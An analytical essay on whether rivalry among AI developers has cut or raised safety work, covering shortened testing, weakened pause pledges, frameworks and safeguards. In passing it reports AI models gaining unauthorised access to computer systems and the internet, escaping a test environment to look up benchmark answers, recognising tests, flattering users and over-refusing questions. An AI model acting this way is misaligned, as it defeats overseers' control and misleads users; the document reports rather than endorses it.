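Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. A company must file such a description of its business, finances and risks before it can sell shares to the American public. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. These arrangements give Anthropic's directors more freedom to spend on safety than an ordinary company's directors might have, but do not require them to spend any particular amount.

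Gan could use the accounts to set an upper limit on Anthropic's computing for paying customers, but had to take the safety figure from the September estimate. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says it plans and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so its ordinary planning produces no separate figure for safety.

Money does not seem to limit Anthropic's safety work. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, but Anthropic told investors that demand for computing power had historically exceeded what it had available. Safety's share of computing power is therefore a better sign of the company's priorities than its share of the budget. Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that it values using its chips for research more than the revenue they could earn from customers, partly because research keeps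 it ahead of rivals. If so, safety research competes for chips mainly with capability research, as the race view assumes, and less with sales.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's remarks about competitors as showing that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve itself. Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but it will slow development only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

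These statements fit the race and common-rule views, but they are evidence of what Anthropic wants investors to know, not of how it divides its resources. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents because investors may sue them over a risk they leave out. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to promise that it will not give up growth unless its competitors do too.

### Why accounts rarely isolate safety

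Company accounts usually divide spending by function, such as research and sales, or by type, such as salaries and computing, rather than by purpose, such as safety. Safety spending is also hard to separate out because the same piece of work often has several purposes.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to weak operational security and to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Reducing that willingness protects outsiders, but it also makes Claude more useful to businesses, which do not want an AI agent that ignores limits. An accountant could reasonably record the work as safety, security or product development, or as legal compliance if a law later required it.

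Suppose a developer devotes 3 percent of its research computing to work that only reduces the risk of catastrophe, 4 percent to making models follow instructions, 5 percent to security and 2 percent to tests required by law. Its safety share is 3 percent by the narrowest definition and 14 percent by the broadest. Without changing its research, the developer could raise its reported share from 3 to 7 percent by counting the work on following instructions as safety.

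Safety research is especially hard to distinguish from capability research because some work is both. Computing power is easier to track. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and measure it, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

### Disclosures that would make the question answerable

The most useful disclosure would be a quarterly figure for safety's share of each developer's computing power, staff and money, using the same definitions at every company. Product safety, catastrophic safety and work that serves both would need separate figures, since the race and innovation views differ on which of them should grow. Developers would also have to publish the totals, or at least their growth rates, so that outsiders could tell whether a falling share came from a cut in safety work or from rapid growth elsewhere. Spending figures would not show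 delayed releases, so developers should also report how long each finished model spent in testing.

Researchers could then compare developers whose leads changed at different times. Suppose Google caught up with Anthropic in one quarter, while the gap between OpenAI and its nearest rival stayed the same. If the share of spending Anthropic devotes to catastrophic safety fell by 1 percentage point more than OpenAI's, a new law or stock market change that affected both companies equally could not explain the difference. One such case would prove little, and five developers reporting for four years would produce only 80 quarterly figures. Developers may also react to rumours of a rival's progress months before the rival releases anything.

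Outside checks would make it harder for developers to improve their figures by relabelling work. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to let them monitor measures such as the use of computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company also published its methods so that other developers could use them. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together. A common rule would therefore allow a test of the common-rule view, provided that reporting began before the rule took effect.

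Competition makes developers reluctant to disclose information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers move faster. A safety share published six months late would reveal far less than that evidence about how to build a better model. If every developer had to publish its share, none would be at a disadvantage by disclosing it. But reports that covered only future quarters would miss the years in which OpenAI's rivals first caught up with it. To study that period, researchers would need the companies to reconstruct their safety shares from old records of staff and computing use.

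## Signs that rivalry has reduced safety work

Developers don't publish the share of their resources that goes to safety, so the best evidence that rivals have made them less careful comes from employees' accounts and company policies. Employees know about tests that outsiders never see, but those who talk to reporters are often unhappy with their employer and usually anonymous. Written policies are easier to check, although a company can weaken a promise without doing less safety work. A case is most convincing when a rival acted first, the developer then changed a safety procedure, and a document or a named person connects the two.

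### Google after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had let only a limited number of people try it. According to CNBC, Google's leaders told staff in mid-December that the company had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation.

Google's caution did not last long. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January, the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would take and create a "green lane" for faster product reviews. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain six weeks later.

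Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google employees and saw internal documents. It reported that Jen Gennai, who led a team that reviewed products for ethical risks, had told colleagues that a product might launch with a fairness score of 80 or 85 percent instead of 99, though child safety still required 100. It also reported that in March her reviewers concluded that Bard could cause harm and was not ready, and that she overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior managers, who chose to launch Bard as a limited experiment with warnings. Google said that responsible AI remained a priority.

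Google's response to ChatGPT is the best documented case, because the company changed its approach to chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's launch and recorded the change in its own presentation. However, the reviewers were mostly worried about bias and bad advice, which are matters of product safety. Google also learned from ChatGPT's launch that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes. A monopolist that learned this another way might also have launched sooner, though with less reason to hurry.

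### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee told the newspaper that the company had "basically failed at the process". A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week was enough to complete them but was not the best way to do it.

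The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's event and that some safety staff worked 20-hour days to finish in time. It also reported that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Its safety report, published in August, rated persuasion as a medium risk, which the company's rules allowed in a released model.

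Unlike the Bard case, this one involves tests for catastrophic risks. The evidence for a connection to Google comes from anonymous sources and the launch date, which is hard to dismiss as a coincidence. But OpenAI did finish the tests, so the likely loss was time to check surprising results and fix any problems the tests had found.

### From months to days

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model and was much cheaper to use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Heads of AI developers rarely say publicly that a rival has changed their company's schedule.

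Three months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of that report, cites its sources as eight people familiar with the work, who also said fewer resources were going to reducing risks. Some testers of the forthcoming o3 model had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4 and was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

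METR, which tested o3 before its release, said publicly that its evaluation was relatively short. Outsource Accelerator also reports that, according to former employees, OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. Even a long test of an earlier version can miss abilities that the model gains in later training.

#### Whether automation explains the shorter tests

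OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, head of its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. New models are also often modest improvements on earlier ones, and repeating every test would be wasteful.

But testers would have to work about 26 times as fast to do six months of work in one week, and some tests can't be done that quickly. A trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work takes as long as the laboratory work does. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Automated tests work best for dangers that someone has already thought of, and a short deadline leaves little time to think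 of others.

Outside testers were still short of time in 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some had days to study a model when they once had weeks. Many also had to share a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Automation cannot explain these complaints, because automated tests are of little use once testers run out of permitted queries. Rivalry is only one possible cause. Tests have also become more expensive, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed a more basic weakness, which is that evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers because developers choose whether to give them access.

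Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing a model just before release is too late, since a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal use. If developers move their testing earlier, the number of days they spend testing just before release will become a worse measure of their effort.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Developers usually publish a report, often called a system card or model card, on a new model's risks and test results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others promised to be open about how they managed such risks. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI all released important models without a report.

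Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that the company had already tested the model for safety. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July, calling it the most intelligent model in the world, but took six weeks to publish a model card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

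Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for the omission. Rivals should scrutinise each other in this way if the innovation view is right, although it is impossible to tell whether the criticism made xAI publish sooner.

These cases are weak evidence that rivalry reduced safety work. No document or employee connected the delays to a particular competitor, and the companies may have done all the tests they would otherwise have done. Rivalry could plausibly have contributed to the delays by speeding up releases, which leaves less time to write reports. Late reports still do some harm, because outsiders cannot check the tests for mistakes until people are already using the model.

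### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many public tests. At the start of December, three years after Google's own emergency, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff. According to The Information and the Wall Street Journal, he told them to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to postpone work on advertising, shopping and health services.

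OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11 and published a safety report the same day. The Journal reported that executives had refused some employees' requests for more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for releasing it that week.

The connection to a rival is clear in this case, but there is little sign that safety work was cut. The projects that Altman postponed were commercial, and a more reliable chatbot may be safer. The Journal reported that staff were to make better use of signals from users, such as which answers they preferred, which does give some cause for concern. Earlier that year, OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT update that flattered people excessively, and it partly blamed training on users' ratings. A company that competes for users' approval can therefore make its product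 worse for some of them.

### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that the company's models need once they reach certain dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

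The same revision also narrowed the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The framework therefore stopped covering persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had raised concern a year earlier. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including through its rules for users.

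Other developers had similar clauses. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under its framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so dangers already posed by other companies' models might not count. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. By October 2024, Anthropic had said it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones.

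The reasoning behind these clauses is that a careful company prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. This argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival's model already gives detailed instructions for making a pathogen, a second model that does so may add little risk. But if AI systems might escape human control, each poorly safeguarded system adds its own risk, as in the version of Gan's model with a fixed hazard per developer.

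Such clauses also make each company's standards depend on how many rivals it has. Suppose each rival independently has a 20 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without good safeguards. A developer with one rival then has a 20 percent chance of being free to lower its requirements. With four rivals, the chance is 59 percent, because one such release is enough. The developer also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it can seldom see all of them.

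Nobody has shown that OpenAI ever used its clause, but it is evidence that the company expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards. The clause also describes how the company might respond.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The change that attracted the most attention came from Anthropic, the developer best known for its concern about safety. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the company's unilateral commitment to pause training. The first version, published in September 2023, had required Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the old policy matched levels of capability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable.

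In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial had given unclear results. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as not currently possible.

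Elsewhere Anthropic spoke more directly about rivals. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the July revision of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". By its own account, then, Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had caused that disadvantage.

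#### What replaced it

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish safety goals and report on its progress. Every three to six months, the company must publish an assessment of its models' risks, and outside experts must review some of these assessments.

An appendix lists the conditions under which Anthropic will delay developing a model that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at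 least as good as theirs.

The first condition closely resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model for public capabilities, in which a leader can invest no more in safety than its lead allows. A close race in which at least one competitor is careless falls between these two conditions, and the appendix requires no delay in that case. According to the race view, this case would also be the most dangerous.

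Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but outsiders cannot hold it to a pause it has only promised to consider. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company is more willing to stop if it trusts its rival to do the same, so a definite promise can benefit even competitors. Promises that all depend on one another can keep an industry careful once every company is careful, but they give no company a reason to be careful before the others are.

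#### Whether the new policy is more realistic

Anthropic defends its new commitments as difficult but achievable, and this defence has some merit. If nobody can meet a requirement, promising to stop until it is met means promising to stop indefinitely, which few people would believe. Keeping a modest promise may do more for safety than breaking an ambitious one. Anthropic also says that the old policy led it to develop better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies.

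Realism explains only part of the change. A lack of technical knowledge would justify replacing an impossible requirement with a possible one, but not letting a requirement lapse when a competitor catches up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that attributing the change to competitive pressure oversimplifies it but "doesn't seem wrong". He adds that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust developers' safety promises at all.

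Anthropic and OpenAI have both since delayed training, at some disadvantage to themselves, despite their weaker written commitments. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027 to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, as calling the delay of at least six weeks very substantial, given that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and gained access to the internet.

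### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, regularly asks experts to grade developers' safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to June 3 from public documents, test results and answers to a questionnaire. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

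The table shows the overall grades from the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, then the summer grades in two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers companies' preparations for keeping AI from threatening humanity's survival, so it is the closest to catastrophic safety.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
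| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

Among the eight companies with two overall grades, the grade fell for four, rose for one and stayed the same for three. The decline is consistent with the view that rivalry has reduced safety work, but a grade can also fall because models have become more dangerous while precautions have stayed the same, or because reviewers have applied stricter standards. The grades also measure policies and published evidence more than spending.

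Rivalry alone also doesn't easily explain the differences between companies, since they all compete in much the same market. Meta's grade improved even though the company was behind, which should not have happened if being behind made companies careless. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, declined to guess whether the top three did better because they were American or because they were the richest and had been working on AI the longest. A company's age and money may affect its grade as much as the competitive pressure it faces.

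The institute's finding about broken promises bears more directly on competition. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had attached conditions to their pledges, while Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely". She describes Anthropic as willing to consider pausing only if its competitors do. This is too strong, because the company also promises to delay if it has a clear lead and reserves the right to pause at other times.

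Four developers moving in the same direction is better evidence of a common cause than one developer doing so. Competition is an obvious candidate, and some of the companies named it. But they also shared a political climate in which the American government cared more about winning the AI race than regulating it. The companies may also have copied one another's wording, since they read each other's policies.

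### The November statement on Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, a group organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

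The signatories, who disagree about much else, include safety researchers, winners of the Nobel Prize and Turing Award, supporters of open-source AI and people who want to develop AI as fast as possible, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The organisers cited Anthropic's removal of its commitments to pause and accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

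The number and variety of signatories show how far trust in Anthropic had fallen, but their signatures add no new facts about its safety work. Some signatories had ties to its competitors. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had advised xAI, and another signatory was one of xAI's founders. Tegmark signed too, although his institute had just ranked Anthropic first in its index. His signature is consistent with that ranking, since Anthropic's grade was only a C+.

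In September, Amodei defended Anthropic's approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the company had tried to put caution before speed and to get companies to compete on safety. He also acknowledged that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", could make the risks worse.

### Whether ambition would do the same without rivals

The statement blames Anthropic's desire for power at least as much as pressure from competitors. In every case here, it is hard to separate the effect of rivalry from other motives. A company that wants to make money has reasons to release a model quickly even if it has no rivals. According to Windows Central, one of the people who described OpenAI's shorter tests told the Financial Times that the company wanted its models out faster because there was more demand for them.

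*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Investors will expect a return on that money however many developers there are, so a single developer with expensive chips and impatient shareholders would also be tempted to shorten its tests.

An ambitious developer has a reason to hurry even without rivals, but a rival can make delay much more expensive. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month for a year, until a better one replaced it. If the developer has no rivals, it can move its whole schedule back by a month. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, the wait costs it about $100 million. If a rival will release the better model on a fixed date, the same delay leaves the developer only 11 months of sales and costs it $1 billion, about ten times as much.

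The timing of events also suggests that the companies were reacting to rivals. Ambition can explain why OpenAI wanted to release GPT-4o in 2024, but not why it chose the day before Google's conference. Google held its chatbot back in the autumn of 2022, even though it wanted profits as much then as it did the following February, when it announced Bard. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026).

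Investors may be less impatient than this argument assumes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of its delay. A share price can rise for many reasons, and investors might react differently to a year-long delay. But the rise doesn't support the idea that shareholders would punish a developer for a six-week delay, even in a close race.

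## Signs that rivalry has raised safety work

Anthropic argues that competition can also make developers more careful, and calls this a "race to the top". In its February 2026 review of its scaling policy, Anthropic said this happens when one company announces a safety practice and encourages its rivals to introduce similar ones. Amodei has said that the pressure on rivals comes from regulators, people choosing where to work and sometimes customers.

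Anthropic first made the claim in September 2023, in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, but that version relied on a different mechanism. The company would have to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, which would give it a commercial reason to solve safety problems. If every frontier developer adopted such a policy, they would all compete to solve them. This mechanism requires something close to a common rule, while the later version of the claim requires only imitation. Dates can help test the later version. If it is correct, then after one developer adopts a precaution that outsiders can see, its rivals should soon do the same without waiting for a government to ask.

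### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published its safety policy on September 19, 2023. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* describes the three documents as sharing a basic structure, in which the developer watches for particular dangerous capabilities. According to Williams and Freund, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted such frameworks by March 2026.

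The order of events and the similarity of the documents suggest that Anthropic influenced its rivals. But *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that shared pressure from regulators could also explain the similarity. Anthropic also credited the basic idea to ARC Evals, now called METR, so other developers could have taken it from the same source.

Government pressure explains the dates at least as well as imitation does. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies for the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023. Six days before that summit, OpenAI announced that it was writing its framework. Google DeepMind released its framework four days before the Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Meta published its framework a week before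 the Paris summit, and Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs at about the same time. If these companies had mainly been responding to rivals, the dates would probably have been more spread out.

Legal requirements became more important later. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says that policies like its own helped inform these rules. Anthropic's example may therefore have influenced its rivals partly through governments, which would support both the common-rule view and the claim about a race to the top.

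Developers can also copy one another in weakening safety commitments. Several have since weakened these frameworks, and Williams and Freund worried that others would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to lower their own commitments. Similarly, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

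### Safeguards against biological weapons

Frameworks are only promises, so the stronger safeguards that developers added in 2025 are better evidence of safety work. In May, Anthropic activated protections called ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI applied its strongest biological safeguards to a new product in July, and Google added precautions to a model in August. Anthropic counts the spread of such classifiers among its policy's successes.

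It is less clear which company was following the other. Anthropic published research on its classifiers in February, OpenAI added a monitor for dangerous biological and chemical requests to two models in April, and Anthropic activated its protections a month later.

A shared danger may explain the timing of the new safeguards better than imitation does. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards after their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Leading developers are usually only months apart in capability, so they would have reached this point at about the same time even if they had ignored each other's precautions. Their frameworks then called for stronger protections. If rivalry helped spread the frameworks, it also contributed indirectly to the safeguards. Legal risk may have contributed too, because a company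 that released a model after such a result would be in a weak position in court if someone used the model in an attack.

These safeguards are the clearest case of several competing developers strengthening protections against catastrophic risks at once, and their moderate cost helps explain why the developers did so. Anthropic says it could introduce the ASL-3 protections alone and at a reasonable cost to its business. It does not expect to be able to do the same with stronger protections. Its 2026 revision moved security against hackers working for governments from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

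Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a limited race to the top. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, provided that it could do so at a similar or lower cost. It does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. Competition under such a rule can spread improvements that every company has the resources to adopt, but the rule does not cover a precaution that would make one company lose its lead.

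### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including planning terrorist attacks and developing biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one set of tests for false statements, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

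The exchange covered both failures that customers may care about, such as inventing facts or refusing reasonable questions, and failures that mainly endanger other people, such as being willing to help a terrorist. No law required the companies to take part, and neither had much to gain commercially from publishing its rival's criticisms of its own models. The researchers' beliefs probably explain the exchange better than competition for customers does. Rivalry still made the results more informative, because each company had tests that the other had not designed its models to pass.

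The companies tested models that were already on sale, so the exchange could not stop a dangerous release. There is also little sign that it changed later models. OpenAI said that GPT-5 did better on several of the problems, but it had released GPT-5 before the two companies published their results. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for safety tests, but the dispute shows that commercial rivalry could easily interrupt an arrangement that depends on each company's permission.

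### Selling one model in two versions

Safeguards can help a company sell a model that it would otherwise have to restrict. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the general public and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

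Suppose a developer could earn $50 million a month by selling a dangerous model only to approved organisations, and $1 billion a month by selling it to everyone. Safeguards that made a general release acceptable would be worth $950 million a month. A close rival would make those safeguards more urgent, because customers who could not buy the model would buy the rival's instead. Competition would therefore give the developer a reason to spend money on preventing catastrophes, even if no customer cared about that.

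The calculation works only if something prevents the developer from selling the model to everyone without safeguards. One obstacle is Anthropic's commitment, in its policy, to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Another is the American government. According to the Future of Life Institute, an earlier Mythos model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote programs to exploit them, in some cases for less than $50 per run. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June 2026. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

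Anthropic's two-version approach is therefore good evidence that safeguards can have commercial value, but it does little to show that rivalry alone creates this value. Without the prospect of government intervention, a less careful developer could leave out the safeguards and earn the same $1 billion.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

Moonshot accepted a measurable loss of capability for the sake of safety when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and simulated practice tasks. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version that Moonshot trained without removing this data.

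Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The earlier model had solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement it could have released. Even with the cuts, the new model was competitive at ordinary programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it scored 65.7 percent on a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

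Moonshot said that it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In its own tests, an open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7 percent of the hacking tasks. The released version of Kimi scored lower than that, but the version without cuts would have scored higher. Moonshot's restraint may therefore depend on how capable its rivals' open models are. If DeepSeek's model had solved 95 percent, releasing the stronger version of Kimi would have extended the abilities of open models much less.

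Government pressure is at least as plausible an explanation as rivalry. A week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have started removing the data before then, although it may have known the proposal was coming. It was also under pressure from the US government, which had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Its previous model had attracted scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up the answers to a benchmark. The company's own beliefs may have mattered too, since it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

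Other leading Chinese developers took similar steps that autumn. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, only 3.6 percent of which came with a safety report from the developer. Tencent then published an 81-page report that included independent tests for extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether one of its models could escape human control. Zhipu (Z.ai) reviewed the security of its new model and released the weights in stages.

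These companies compete with one another, so they may have been copying visible precautions, as Anthropic's claim predicts. They may also have been responding to their government, which added loss of control to its AI safety framework in September and soon afterwards announced plans for new AI laws. Thorbecke attributes their behaviour to debates abroad and pressure at home. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed, which may have been a safety precaution but also prevents rivals from copying the model.

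### Whether business customers pay for safety

If customers reward safety, a developer with a reputation for it should win business. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, found some evidence of this. An executive at the business software company Salesforce said that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Anthropic was also earning slightly more than OpenAI from selling other software developers access to its models ($3.1 billion compared with $2.9 billion).

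Most of the customers in Kahn's article gave other reasons for their choice. The design company Figma chose Claude for one product because it wrote good code. Microsoft found it better at spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 10 to 15 minutes. Kahn concludes that Claude was winning business customers largely because it performed better on tasks they cared about. He adds that they were paying more for Claude than for rival models, but might stop once the performance gap narrowed.

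An Anthropic executive told Kahn that customers valued a model that rarely made things up and did what they asked. These traits are a form of product safety, but they are hard to separate from quality. A customer choosing a safer model over a more capable one at the same price would be better evidence, but Kahn does not describe such a case.

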